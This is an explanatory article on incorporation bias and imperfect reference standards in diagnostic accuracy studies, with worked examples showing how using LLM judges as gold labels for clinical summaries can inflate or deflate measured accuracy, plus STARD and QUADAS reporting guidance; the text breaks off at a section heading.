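# Incorporation bias in diagnostic accuracy studies and in the use of LLM judges as the reference standard for clinical summaries

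## Diagnostic accuracy studies and LLM judges: the basic ideas

Incorporation bias is an error in studies that measure how accurate a diagnostic test is. It arises when the test's result helps to decide which patients count as having the disease. Researchers are then partly checking the test against itself, which usually makes it look better than it is. Medical researchers have written about this problem for decades, and it is now relevant to large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. LLMs can summarise patients' records, and developers can use another LLM to judge whether the summaries are correct. If they treat that model's verdicts as the truth, the evaluation may be circular in the same way.

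### How a diagnostic accuracy study works

In a diagnostic accuracy study, researchers give a test to a group of patients and use another method to establish which of them had the condition. Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016) define the usual terms in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*. The *index test* is the test under evaluation, and the *target condition* is what it should detect. The *reference standard* is the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. A *gold standard* would be a reference standard with no errors, but few reference standards are that accurate.

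A recent study from Valladolid in Spain shows how the numbers come about. Delgado Benito, Ramos-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Troponin in a Prehospital Blood Sample and Risk Scores*, took blood from 333 adults with chest pain when an ambulance crew first reached them. They later measured troponin in it, a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle suffers damage. They then recorded who, within 30 days, died, had a heart attack caused by a clot in a diseased artery, or needed an unplanned procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. With 780 nanograms per litre as the cut-off for a positive test, their reported group sizes and event rates give this table:

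| | Event within 30 days | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troponin at or above the cut-off | 68 (true positives) | 30 (false positives) | 98 |
| Troponin below the cut-off | 14 (false negatives) | 221 (true negatives) | 235 |
| Total | 82 | 251 | 333 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the target condition whom the test flags: 68 of 82, or 83%. *Specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test clears: 221 of 251, or 88%. Both run down the columns. A doctor with a result in hand wants to read along the rows instead. The *positive predictive value* is the share of positive results that are right (68 of 98, or 69%), and the *negative predictive value* is the share of negative results that are right (221 of 235, or 94%). *Prevalence* is the share of the whole group with the condition, here 82 of 333, or about 25%. (Strictly, this is a prognostic study, since some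 of the events came after the blood sample. The table works the same way.)

Predictive values depend heavily on prevalence. If only 5% of the patients had gone on to an event, a test with the same sensitivity and specificity would have had a positive predictive value of about 27%. Researchers can also fix the prevalence unintentionally when they select patients. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) describes a study of spinal abscess that included two patients without an abscess for each patient with one, and reported a positive predictive value of 83% for a classic set of symptoms. That figure holds only where one patient in three has an abscess, a prevalence that no emergency department has. Kohn and colleagues also reject the overall percentage of correct results as a measure, because a test that always comes out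 negative is 99.9% accurate if one person in a thousand has the disease.

All of these figures assume that the reference standard has put each patient in the right column. When it puts a patient in the wrong one, a correct index test result is counted as an error, or an incorrect result as a success. The study therefore reports *apparent accuracy*, meaning accuracy against the reference standard that the researchers used, which may be higher or lower than accuracy against the truth.

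### When the test helps to define the disease

Cardiologists define a heart attack partly by troponin. *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, by Mills, Newby and colleagues (2026), sets out the current definition. The clinical diagnosis requires a rising or falling troponin level, with at least one value above the normal limit for the patient's sex. It also requires some sign that a poor blood supply caused the damage, such as symptoms, changes on an electrocardiogram or findings on a scan. This definition is reasonable in medical practice, but it causes a problem when a study uses it to measure how well troponin detects heart attacks. The study's results cannot include a heart attack without raised troponin, because the definition does not count it as a heart attack.

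Kohn and colleagues found a study that reported how accurately troponin T predicted major cardiac events. Those events included heart attack, which the study defined by raised troponin T. The index test result was therefore part of the reference standard. This is incorporation bias, and it inflates the estimates of both sensitivity and specificity.

The Valladolid study is a less clear-cut case. The hospital cardiologists could not have seen the ambulance result, because the laboratory produced it only after the emergency was over. But they did use the hospital's own troponin measurements in making the diagnosis. The investigators then classed 157 patients, all with normal hospital troponin and no other sign of a coronary event, as free of heart attack without further review. Delgado Benito and colleagues call this incorporation bias and warn that it may have inflated their result. First10EM's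 *Incorporation bias*, an entry in an emergency medicine blog's catalogue of biases, similarly says that using a different troponin assay for the diagnosis does not remove the circularity.

Delgado Benito and colleagues offer one reason to think that incorporation bias does not explain all of troponin's apparent accuracy. They measured how often a randomly chosen patient with an event had a higher troponin level than one without. The figure was 0.916 for the ambulance sample and only 0.821 for the first hospital sample, which did feed into the diagnosis. If circularity alone explained the results, the hospital sample should have had the higher figure. However, the comparison does not establish how much of the 0.916 is genuine, and they advise caution about the absolute figure.

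Incorporation can also enter through a doctor's judgement, where it is harder to see. Worster and Carpenter (2008), in *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, discuss a study of X-rays and CT scans for detecting blocked shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain, in children. The reference standard was the neurosurgeon's decision to operate, and the neurosurgeons had almost certainly looked at the scans. The scans still performed poorly. Since the bias would have made them look more accurate than they were, their true performance was probably even worse, so the study's unfavourable conclusion held. Worster and Carpenter argue that incorporation bias is a problem when a test appears to perform very well.

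### Neighbouring errors

*Review bias* arises when the person who interprets one test knows the result of the other, as when a radiologist searches a scan harder after hearing that an earlier test was positive. *Verification bias* arises when the index test result affects who gets the reference standard, or which reference standard they get. Kohn and colleagues give an extreme example, a study that enrolled only children whose appendix had been removed. It found pain in the lower right abdomen to be 96% sensitive and 5% specific for appendicitis, because almost no child reached surgery without that pain.

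*Imperfect reference standard bias* arises when the reference standard misclassifies some patients, whether or not that standard is related to the index test. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, cite an early study of chest CT for COVID-19 that used a single swab test as its reference standard. Such swabs miss some early infections, so some of the scans the study counted as false positives may have been correct.

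The direction of the distortion depends on whether the two methods tend to fail on the same patients. If their errors are independent, an imperfect reference standard makes the index test look worse than it is. If their errors coincide often enough, the index test looks better than it is, because a shared mistake counts as agreement. Statisticians call such correlated errors *conditional dependence*. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) describes how this happens in dentistry. An AI system and the dentist who labels its test cases often read the same X-ray, and if the X-ray does not show a lesion, both miss it. One commercial product family had a sensitivity of 92.3% against people reading the same X-rays and 47.9% against specialists reading separate three-dimensional scans. The two evaluations also differed in size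 and patients, so the gap illustrates the effect but does not measure its size.

Definitions of incorporation bias vary. Kohn and colleagues count review bias as a form of it, while the Catalog of Bias, an online reference work, lists incorporation bias under verification bias. Alkhattab and Bokhary reserve "incorporation" for cases where the index test's own result forms part of the reference standard. Under their narrower definition, the Valladolid study would involve two related measurements rather than incorporation. This definition has a practical advantage because it separates problems that need different remedies. Hiding the AI system's output from the dentist keeps that output out of the labels, but it doesn't prevent errors that both make because the X-ray is misleading.

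### Clinical summaries and how they go wrong

A clinical summary condenses a patient's record for a reader who has no time to read all of it. A *hospital course* describes one admission: why the patient came in, what the staff found and did, and how the patient responded. A *discharge summary* usually includes a hospital course and adds the diagnoses, medicines and follow-up plans that the next doctor needs. A multi-note record summary draws on several visits, often to different departments. Liao and Chen's lecture at the University of Wisconsin, *AI Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, describes summaries of this kind, written by an LLM, that condensed a patient's previous three to five encounters for a specialist about to see that patient.

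Their lecture includes an invented example of a faulty summary. According to the note, a patient had a kidney injury, and creatinine, a waste product the kidneys should clear, peaked at 2.1 and improved to 1.3 by discharge. In one summary, creatinine has risen to 2.1 at discharge. The number and most of the words appear in the note, but the summary shows the patient getting worse instead of better. Automatic measures such as ROUGE, which counts the overlap in wording between a summary and a reference text, can score this summary above a correct one that uses different words.

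Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2024) reviewed how researchers grade such texts. Their paper, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain*, uses *hallucination* for information that does not follow from the source material, including claims that contradict it. The false creatinine story would count as one. An *omission* is missing information that a medical professional would have included, such as the kidney injury. Summaries can also get the emphasis wrong. For example, a summary may be accurate and include everything important, but mention the kidney injury only in half a sentence after a long account of a rash that cleared up years ago.

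Omissions are harder to find than invented facts. A reader can check an invented fact by looking for it in the record. To find an omission, the reader has to go through the whole record and decide what the summary should have included, and two competent doctors may decide differently. Records also contain contradictions and mistakes, as Croxford and colleagues note. To put summaries into a two-by-two table, researchers must first choose a target condition, such as "contains a serious error". No laboratory test can detect that condition, so someone has to read the summaries and judge which ones have it.

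### From clinicians to LLM judges

Clinicians' ratings are the usual reference standard for summaries, and they are expensive. Liao and Chen report that a Wisconsin group built a rating instrument, the PDSQI-9, with nine attributes, including whether a summary is accurate, thorough, succinct and useful. Seven physicians, after training on example cases, used it to rate 779 summaries. The notes behind a summary had a median length of about 3,000 words. Each evaluation took a physician about ten minutes, or $50 at $300 an hour, so rating a set of that size takes about 130 hours of physicians' time and costs roughly $39,000. A developer who changes the summarising model, or only its instructions, needs new ratings. Croxford and colleagues add that raters' experience affects how they interpret a rubric, and that using more raters would reduce this effect but increase the cost.

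An *LLM judge* is a language model instructed to do the rater's job. In the Wisconsin setup, the prompt (the text the model receives) contained the patient's notes, the summary, the PDSQI-9 rubric with a description of each attribute, and instructions for the task. The median prompt was about 4,700 words long. Using such a prompt on its own is called zero-shot prompting, and adding a few graded examples is called few-shot prompting. With o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, one evaluation took 16 seconds and cost two cents. At that price, evaluating the 779 summaries cost about $16.

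An LLM judge's output depends on its instructions. The judge may score each attribute, often from 1 to 5, assign a label such as "serious error" or "no serious error", or choose the better of two summaries of the same record. Only a label fits directly into a two-by-two table. A score first needs a cut-off, as troponin does, and a pairwise choice identifies the better summary but not whether either is safe. Croxford and colleagues warn that the output can change with the wording of the prompt and the version of the model, so "an LLM judge" is a specific method only once the evaluator has fixed both.

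The make-up of the test set matters here, as it did for spinal abscess. The Wisconsin group wanted summaries of varying quality, so they prompted for some bad ones, in some cases by encouraging false information. This is a sensible way to test a rating instrument, but the predictive values would not apply to a hospital where serious errors are rarer.

An LLM judge is the index test when evaluators check it against clinicians. Evaluators can also use the judge in place of clinicians, and its labels then become the *gold labels*, the labels treated as correct. Suppose a hospital buys software that flags serious errors in summaries and uses an LLM judge to decide which summaries contain one. If the software and the judge run on the same model with similar prompts, they will mostly agree, and the software will look accurate even where both are wrong. If they run on two models trained on much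 the same text, the situation is closer to that of the two troponin assays, or of the dentist and the AI system that share an X-ray. An unrelated judge that makes its own mistakes could instead make good software look bad. When a judge's labels stand in for the truth, is apparent accuracy inflated as it is in medicine, and if so, does the inflation come from incorporation or from errors that the models share?

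## How including the test in the reference standard changes sensitivity and specificity

Suppose the hospital tries its error-flagging software, T, on 1,000 summaries, 200 of which contain a serious error. T flags 140 of the 200 faulty summaries and wrongly flags 80 of the 800 sound ones, so its sensitivity is 70% and its specificity is 90%. The hospital doesn't know these figures, because it doesn't know which summaries are faulty. It has only the verdicts of a reviewer, S, who could be a doctor or an LLM judge. S catches 80% of the faulty summaries and clears 95% of the sound ones. The accuracy the hospital calculates for T depends on how it uses S, and T's apparent sensitivity on these summaries can be anything from under 50% to 100%.

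### A separate reviewer with independent errors

Start with the case where S works without T's output and makes unrelated mistakes. Independence has a precise meaning here: among the faulty summaries, S is as likely to catch one that T missed as one that T caught, and the same goes for false alarms among the sound ones. The counts then follow by multiplication. T and S both flag 200 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 112 of the faulty summaries and 800 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 4 of the sound ones. Filling in the other cells the same way gives this table:

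| | S labels it faulty | S labels it sound |
|---|---|---|
| T flags it | 116 (112 faulty, 4 sound) | 104 (28 faulty, 76 sound) |
| T clears it | 84 (48 faulty, 36 sound) | 696 (12 faulty, 684 sound) |
| Total | 200 | 800 |

The hospital sees only the first number in each cell. T flags 116 of the 200 summaries that S labels faulty, an apparent sensitivity of 58%, and clears 696 of the 800 that S labels sound, an apparent specificity of 87%. Both figures are too low. S labels the right number of summaries faulty only by coincidence, since 160 of the 200 are faulty and 40 are sound. T flags 70% of the 160 and 10% of the 40, which makes 116 in total, or 58% of the 200. T correctly clears the other 36 sound summaries, but the hospital counts them as misses.

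Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, derive formulas that cover any such case. Write *p* for the prevalence of faulty summaries, and *Se* and *Sp* for the true sensitivity and specificity of T and S:

$$\text{apparent sensitivity} = \frac{p\,Se_T\,Se_S + (1-p)(1-Sp_T)(1-Sp_S) + C}{p\,Se_S + (1-p)(1-Sp_S)}$$

$$\text{apparent specificity} = \frac{(1-p)\,Sp_T\,Sp_S + p\,(1-Se_T)(1-Se_S) + C}{(1-p)\,Sp_S + p\,(1-Se_S)}$$

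The numerator of the first formula is the share of all summaries that both T and S flag. Its first term covers the faulty summaries that both correctly flag (112 in 1,000), and its second covers the sound ones that both wrongly flag (4 in 1,000). The denominator is the share that S flags. The second formula divides the share of summaries that both clear (684 sound and 12 faulty in 1,000) by the share that S clears. *C* measures how far the errors of T and S coincide, and it is zero when those errors are independent.

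Subtracting the true values shows where the distortion comes from:

$$\text{apparent} - \text{true sensitivity} = \frac{C - (1-p)(1-Sp_S)\,J}{\text{share that S flags}}$$

$$\text{apparent} - \text{true specificity} = \frac{C - p\,(1-Se_S)\,J}{\text{share that S clears}}$$

*J* is $Se_T + Sp_T - 1$, which is how much more often T flags a faulty summary than a sound one, here 70% minus 10%, or 0.6. Any useful test has a positive *J*, so when *C* is zero, neither measure can come out too high. The loss in sensitivity comes from the reviewer's false alarms, and the loss in specificity from the reviewer's misses.

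A better test's apparent sensitivity and specificity also fall further, because its *J* is larger. Flawless software would have an apparent sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95% against S, because the hospital would count each of S's mistakes as the software's. The loss in sensitivity is much larger when prevalence is low. If only 50 of the 1,000 summaries were faulty, S would flag 40 of them along with 47 or 48 sound ones, and T's apparent sensitivity would fall to 37%.

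*Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy of campylobacter diagnostic tests* evaluated tests for a gut infection in 623 patient samples. The usual reference standard is bacterial culture, which misses some infections. The study instead used a latent class model, a statistical method that infers each patient's unknown infection status from the pattern of results across several tests. The model estimated sensitivities of 98.5% and 97.2% for two of the newer tests. Using culture as the reference gave lower sensitivity and specificity for every index test than the model did.

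### Letting the test's verdict count

The hospital might worry that S misses errors and decide to count a summary as faulty if either T or S flags it. The reference then labels 116 + 104 + 84 = 304 summaries faulty. T flags 220 of them, so its apparent sensitivity is 72.4%. Both T and S cleared the other 696, so T's apparent specificity is 100%. It can't be lower, because any summary T flags is now faulty by definition, and T's 80 false alarms all count as correct.

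If the hospital worries about false alarms instead, it might count a summary as faulty only when both T and S flag it. That leaves 116 faulty summaries. T flagged all of them, so its apparent sensitivity is 100%. Of the remaining 884, T cleared 780, for an apparent specificity of 88.2%. Those 780 now include 48 summaries with errors that S caught and T missed, which are counted as correctly cleared.

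Neither 100% figure reflects the quality of the software, because a program that flagged summaries at random would also have perfect specificity under the "either" rule and perfect sensitivity under the "both" rule.

The other half of each result is harder to interpret. Under the "both" rule, T's apparent specificity of 88.2% is above the 87% it scored against S alone but below its true 90%, so whether incorporation raised or lowered it depends on the comparison. Kohn and colleagues describe incorporation as inflating both sensitivity and specificity compared with a study that uses an independent gold standard. The Catalog of Bias warns that incorporation can raise or lower them, but doesn't name a comparator. The warning is correct if the comparison is with the true values, since the "both" rule puts T's specificity below its true value.

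To isolate the effect of circularity, we can compare each combined reference with an imaginary, equally accurate independent reviewer. For instance, the "either" rule flags 94% of the faulty summaries and passes 85.5% of the sound ones, so its matching reviewer does the same. The table gives T's apparent sensitivity and specificity against each kind of reference. Its last row adds another reviewer, R, who is as accurate as S and whose errors are independent of S's and T's.

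| How the hospital decides that a summary is faulty | Accuracy of that reference (sensitivity / specificity) | T's apparent accuracy | T's apparent accuracy against an equally good independent reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| T or S flags it | 94% / 85.5% | 72.4% / 100% | 47.1% / 89.0% |
| T and S both flag it | 56% / 99.5% | 100% / 88.2% | 67.9% / 84.0% |
| At least two of T, S and R flag it | 86.4% / 98.8% | 78.0% / 90.5% | 66.8% / 88.0% |

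In this comparison, sensitivity and specificity both rise every time, as Kohn and colleagues would predict, but the size of the rise depends on the rule. The "either" rule adds 25 points to sensitivity and 11 to specificity, while the two-out-of-three rule adds 11 points to sensitivity and 2 or 3 to specificity.

A hospital can end up using the two-out-of-three rule without intending T to count toward the label. Suppose it compares T with S, accepts their verdict where they agree, and sends only the disagreements to R, because R is an expensive reviewer. A summary is then labelled faulty exactly when at least two of the three flag it, so T counts as much as either reviewer. Medical statisticians call this procedure *discrepant analysis*. Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues (2013), in *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, describe a variant in which observers re-read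 coronary scans only where the index test and the reference disagreed. They argue that such re-reading can only increase agreement, and so can only overestimate accuracy.

Whether greater agreement with the reference means that accuracy is overestimated also depends on the comparator. Subtil and colleagues considered a setting typical of infections such as chlamydia, with 10% prevalence, an index test that is 90% sensitive and 90% specific, and references that are only 60% sensitive and 95% specific. If errors are independent, their formulas give the index test an apparent sensitivity of about 56% against a single reference and 94% under discrepant analysis, which is much closer to the true 90%. Discrepant analysis also slightly underestimates specificity, at 89.5%. Subtil and colleagues accept the usual objection that the test helps to determine its own reference, but still find discrepant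 analysis the least distorted of the methods they compared in most of that setting. Incorporation is therefore not always the most serious problem a study can have, but researchers would have to know the accuracy of every test involved to tell whether they were in such a setting.

Including a test in the reference standard changes its measured accuracy only if the test's results change how some cases are classified. *Analytical and Clinical Evaluation of a Fully Automated Direct-from-Whole-Blood Multiplex PCR Assay* evaluates a test for microbial DNA in blood. The original reference standard included the test's own results, and the test detected 45 of 47 organisms (95.74%). At a reviewer's request, the investigators recalculated with a reference that required agreement between at least two of the four other methods. One organism dropped out, and the figure became 44 of 46 (95.65%). It barely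 changed because the other methods had already confirmed nearly everything the test found. The recalculation rules out incorporation as a major source of the high figure, but not the possibility that all the methods missed some organisms.

### Composite references that leave the test out

The "either" and "both" rules can change sensitivity and specificity even when the index test is not part of the reference standard. A *composite reference standard* combines several tests or raters by a fixed rule, and researchers often build one because no single reference is good enough. Naaktgeboren and colleagues give an example with 100 people, modelled on a study of a rapid test for trichomoniasis, a sexually transmitted infection. The reference combines culture and microscopy but not the rapid test. If a positive result on either is enough, the rapid test has a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity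 of 98%. If both must be positive, the figures are 96% and 80%. Only the rule differs between the two calculations, so a change in accuracy after a change of rule is not evidence of incorporation.

Adding more reviewers doesn't always help either. Suppose the hospital leaves T out of the reference standard and labels a summary faulty if any reviewer flags it, where all the reviewers are as accurate as S and err independently. T's apparent sensitivity is then 58% with one reviewer, 53% with two and 48% with three. Each new reviewer finds a few of the remaining errors but also adds false alarms, which at this prevalence soon outnumber the newly found errors. T's apparent specificity, however, rises to almost 90%.

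Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015), in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, state that a composite of this kind is sure to improve on a single imperfect reference only when every component has perfect specificity and the composite's errors are independent of the index test's. *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* adds that estimates based on composites change with prevalence, so two studies that use the same rule may not be comparable.

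### Correlated errors without incorporation

In the next case, S is again the only reviewer and works without T's output, but T and S tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both might fail to notice that the summary omits a drug allergy if the record mentions it only once, and both might object to an unusual dose that is correct. Kohn and colleagues think this situation is the more common one in medicine, because mild or early disease is hard for any test to detect, and a condition that resembles the disease can cause false positives on several tests at once.

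The *covariance* of two tests measures the overlap. Among faulty summaries, it is the share that both T and S flag minus the share that both would flag if their errors were independent. Suppose it is 0.07. Then the two both flag 63% of the faulty summaries instead of 56%, or 126 instead of 112. T still catches 140 in total and S still catches 160, so the number that both miss must also rise by 14, from 12 to 26. Among the sound summaries, suppose the covariance is 0.0225. Shared false alarms then rise by 18, from 4 to 22, and so does the number that both correctly clear. The term *C* in the formulas is the average of the two covariances, weighted by prevalence:

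$$C = p\,c_{\text{faulty}} + (1-p)\,c_{\text{sound}} = 0.2 \times 0.07 + 0.8 \times 0.0225 = 0.032$$

That means T and S both flag 32 more summaries and both clear 32 more. T now flags 148 of the 200 summaries that S labels faulty and clears 728 of the 800 that S labels sound. Its apparent sensitivity is 74% and its apparent specificity is 91%, both higher than the true values, even though T played no part in the labels.

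Correlation between the errors of T and S inflates T's measured sensitivity and specificity only if it adds more than 24 summaries to each count of agreements. With independent errors, T and S agreed on 116 of the 200 positives, 24 fewer than T's true sensitivity of 70% would give, and on 696 of the 800 negatives, 24 fewer than its true specificity of 90% would give. Here the correlation adds 32 to each count. The two covariances are half the largest that these accuracies allow and correspond to correlation coefficients of about 0.38 and 0.34, so T and S are far from being copies of each other. With the largest possible covariances, T's measured sensitivity would be 90% and its measured specificity 95%.

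Researchers have often treated the direction of the bias as more certain than it is. Kohn and colleagues state in their summary table that correlated errors raise both sensitivity and specificity. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) traces a similar claim to a 1990 paper by Valenstein, who concluded that highly correlated errors inflate accuracy but never defined "highly". *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test accuracy* (Walter, Macaskill and colleagues, 2012) showed that estimates can be biased in either direction when errors are positively correlated. When the test and reference are both 80% sensitive and 80% specific and their errors are moderately correlated, the study underestimates sensitivity and overestimates specificity at low prevalence, and does the reverse at high prevalence.

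The hospital example shows a similar pattern. If the covariances stay the same but only 5% of summaries are faulty, T's apparent sensitivity is about 66%, which is too low, and its apparent specificity is about 92%, which is too high. With the same software and reviewer, an evaluation could therefore overstate sensitivity on a test set full of planted errors and understate it on ordinary summaries.

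#### Whooping cough

Kohn and colleagues use a study of pertussis (whooping cough) to show how a separate reference can inflate sensitivity. Researchers used bacterial culture, PCR (which detects the bacterium's DNA) and blood tests for antibodies to test 212 patients with fits of coughing, and concluded that 27 had pertussis. Culture found 8 of the 27 and PCR found 10, so the true sensitivity of PCR was 37%. But PCR was positive in 5 of the 8 patients with a positive culture, so a study that used culture as its reference would have reported a sensitivity of 62.5%.

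If the two tests had erred independently, they would have found about 3 patients in common. They found 5, which gives a covariance of about 0.075 among the true cases. Culture has almost no false positives to lower PCR's apparent sensitivity, so any positive correlation between the tests among true cases inflates it. PCR also found 5 real cases that culture had missed. A study using culture as the reference standard would count these as false positives, lowering PCR's apparent specificity to 97.5%.

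With only eight culture-positive patients, one more or one fewer match would change the apparent sensitivity by 12.5 percentage points. The "true" values also depend on the assumption that neither culture nor PCR gives false positives. Kohn and colleagues consider the evidence for this assumption good, but it means that PCR's perfect specificity was assumed rather than measured.

#### Estimating an overlap that nobody can see

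Calculating the covariance requires the true labels, and researchers who had those would not need an imperfect reference. Obradović instead calculated the range of true accuracy compatible with the data. He applied the method to BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test that its manufacturer had compared with PCR. The test appeared to miss 8.3% of infections in the study's interim results and 15.4% in the final results. Obradović assumed that PCR has no false positives but detects only 90% of infections. If the rapid test also missed every infection that PCR missed, it would detect 84.6% of the 90% that PCR detects, or 76.1% of all infections, and miss 23.9%. At best, it would miss 20%. If the two tests had erred independently, it would have missed 15.4%, which is outside that range. Under his assumptions, then, the two tests tended to miss the same infections, which made the rapid test look better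 than it was.

Obradović also defines what it means for two tests to fail together. They have a "tendency to wrongly agree" if, when the reference is wrong about a case, the index test is more likely than not to make the same mistake. T meets this definition in the correlated version of the hospital's example, where it misses 26 of the 40 errors that S misses and flags 22 of the 40 sound summaries that S wrongly flags. Whether language models have this tendency is an empirical question.

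Shared errors can also distort a choice between two products. Suppose another program, U, has the same true accuracy as T, but its errors are independent of S's. Measured against S, T has 74% sensitivity and 91% specificity, while U has 58% and 87%. The hospital would buy T because of a 16-point gap in sensitivity that does not exist. Simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* showed the same pattern, with differences in sensitivity and specificity between two tests strongly biased only when one test's errors closely matched those of the reference and the other's did not.

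This makes it hard to tell what caused a high score. Subtil and colleagues show that a discrepant-analysis reference can be rewritten as a single imperfect reference whose errors covary with the index test's. The covariance is positive even if all the tests err independently, because the index test is one of the inputs to the reference. In the hospital's two-out-of-three vote, the covariance among faulty summaries is 0.067, close to the 0.07 for the separate reviewer with shared blind spots. Someone who sees only the final two-by-two table cannot tell whether incorporation or shared blind spots produced the agreement, and has to find out how the labels were made.

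### Reviewers who see the test's result

Most reference standards that rely on judgement have no fixed rule for combining the evidence. A panel of experts discusses each patient's file and agrees on a diagnosis. If the file includes the index test result, that result can influence the diagnosis. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of BNP, a blood test for heart failure, in which two cardiologists decided which patients had heart failure. The cardiologists did not know the BNP results, but they saw the chest X-rays. The study reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. Kohn and colleagues object that this finding shows only how much weight the cardiologists gave to heart size.

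The hospital's example can illustrate the effect of this influence. Suppose panel S would produce the first table of this section if it worked alone, but it sees T's verdicts and adopts them in a quarter of the disagreements. It changes 26 of the 104 labels where only T flagged an error, and 21 of the 84 where only the panel did. T's apparent sensitivity rises from 58% to 69%, and its apparent specificity from 87% to 90%. If the panel adopts T's verdict in half of the disagreements, the figures are 80% and 93%. If it always does, T's verdicts become the reference standard and T scores 100% on both.

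The fixed rules are special cases here. A panel that always accepts T's flags but ignores its clearances is applying the "either" rule. A panel that withdraws its own objection whenever T has cleared a summary, but never adds one because of T, is applying the "both" rule. Real panels fall somewhere in between. They may well lean towards the "either" rule because, as Pavlou and colleagues note, a positive result may make readers search harder. But nobody has recorded how much weight the panel gives to the test, and that weight may change from one case to the next or depend on who the panel's most persuasive member is.

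In the version where the panel defers to T a quarter of the time, T's apparent sensitivity and specificity almost match their true values of 70% and 90%. The panel's own errors lower the figures, its deference raises them, and at that rate the two effects happen to nearly cancel.

The two-by-two table can't show whether the panel was right to change its mind, either. The 26 summaries it relabelled as faulty might all contain real errors that it had overlooked, in which case T's flags improved the reference standard, or they might all be T's false alarms. T's apparent accuracy is the same in both cases, because the table records only that T and the panel now agree.

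There is an argument for letting a panel see the test being evaluated. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn’s disease)*, the protocol for a study of two ways to scan the small bowel, explains that no single test can settle whether a patient has active Crohn's disease there. Showing the panel the scans under evaluation could make them look more accurate than they are, but hiding them could lead the panel to misdiagnose patients. The panel could record a verdict without the scans, then see them and make a final decision, but the investigators judged this impractical in a study of that size. Where this is feasible, it shows how often the panel changed its mind and in which direction, though a second, independent check would still be needed to establish whether the changes were correct.

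## What STARD and QUADAS say about incorporation

A two-by-two table does not show how the researchers made the labels, so readers have to look for that in the written report. Two sets of guidance for medical researchers are relevant here. STARD, the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies, lists what researchers should report about a study. QUADAS, a quality assessment tool, is for systematic reviewers, who collect all the studies of a test and judge how likely each one is to be biased.

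Reviewers can make that judgement only if the paper includes the relevant facts. Otherwise they have to answer "unclear". A fully reported study can still be unsound. The hospital could count its software's own verdicts toward the reference standard, describe how it did so, and satisfy every item in STARD.

### STARD items that can reveal incorporation

STARD first appeared in 2003, and the current version, from 2015, has 30 items. None mentions incorporation by name, but five can help a reader spot it. Suppose the hospital publishes its evaluation of T, in which it counted a summary as faulty if either T or the reviewer S flagged it.

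Item 10b, the most useful of the five, requires authors to describe the reference standard in enough detail for someone else to replicate it. Nobody could replicate the "either" rule without knowing that T's verdict is part of it, so a report that mentions only "expert review" would fall short. In their item-by-item explanation, Cohen and colleagues also want authors to specify which patients received which reference standard if there was more than one. That would reveal discrepant analysis, in which an extra reviewer sees only the disagreements. However, their sample text for item 10 describes how a laboratory measured troponin as an index test, so authors won't find a model description of a reference standard there.

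Item 11 covers the reasons for choosing a reference standard when alternatives exist. Cohen and colleagues accept practical and ethical reasons as well as clinical ones. The investigators in the Crohn's disease study could use this item to explain why their panel needed to see the scans under evaluation. The hospital would have to explain why it didn't rely on S alone.

STARD comes closest to addressing incorporation in item 13b, under which authors report whether the people who assessed the reference standard had access to clinical information and index test results. Cohen and colleagues explain that the index test result may guide the assessors' classification, in which case the accuracy estimates "will be too high", and that tests requiring subjective interpretation are especially vulnerable. They add that the point of the item is "not that blinding is desirable or undesirable", but that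 readers need the information to interpret the findings.

These two statements are compatible, because a reporting guideline can require authors to disclose a practice without forbidding it. But the first statement is too strong if "too high" means higher than the test's true accuracy. When the hospital's panel adopted T's verdict in a quarter of the cases where the two disagreed, T's apparent accuracy was almost the same as its true accuracy.

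Item 13b can also miss incorporation because it concerns what the assessors knew. S might read every summary without seeing T's output, and the hospital might then combine the two sets of verdicts in a spreadsheet. The hospital could truthfully report that its reviewer was blind to T's results, even though 104 summaries count as faulty only because T flagged them. A reader could learn this only from the description under item 10b.

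Item 23 requires a cross-tabulation of the index test results against the reference standard, and an empty cell in that table can be a sign of incorporation. The hospital's table would have no false positives under the "either" rule and no false negatives under the "both" rule. A very good test or a small study can also produce an empty cell, so this is a reason to reread the description of the reference standard rather than proof of incorporation. Under the two-out-of-three vote, T would still have about 78 false positives and 40 false negatives, so the table would not look unusual. STARD does not require authors to tabulate the index test against each component of a composite, although that would help readers recalculate accuracy with the index test left out of the composite.

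Item 26 covers the study's limitations, including sources of potential bias. An example is the warning by Delgado Benito and colleagues that incorporation may have inflated their troponin result. But authors can give such a warning only if they have noticed the problem.

### The incorporation question in three versions of QUADAS

The first version of QUADAS, from 2003, included a question about incorporation. Reviewers answer each of the 14 QUADAS items "yes", "no" or "unclear", and "yes" is always the good answer. The University of Bristol reproduces the full list. Item 7 is whether the reference standard was independent of the index test, which a note in brackets defines as "the index test did not form part of the reference standard". This is narrower than statistical independence, so a study could pass item 7 and still have strongly correlated errors.

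The later versions treat incorporation differently, while keeping questions on two neighbouring problems:

| | Was the index test part of the reference standard? | Does the reference standard classify patients correctly? | Were its assessors blind to the index test result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUADAS (2003) | Item 7 | Item 3 | Item 11 |
| QUADAS-2 (2011) | No core question | First question on the reference standard | Second question on the reference standard |
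| QUADAS-3 (2026) | Question 3.4 | Question 3.1 | Question 3.6 |

#### Why item 7 was in doubt

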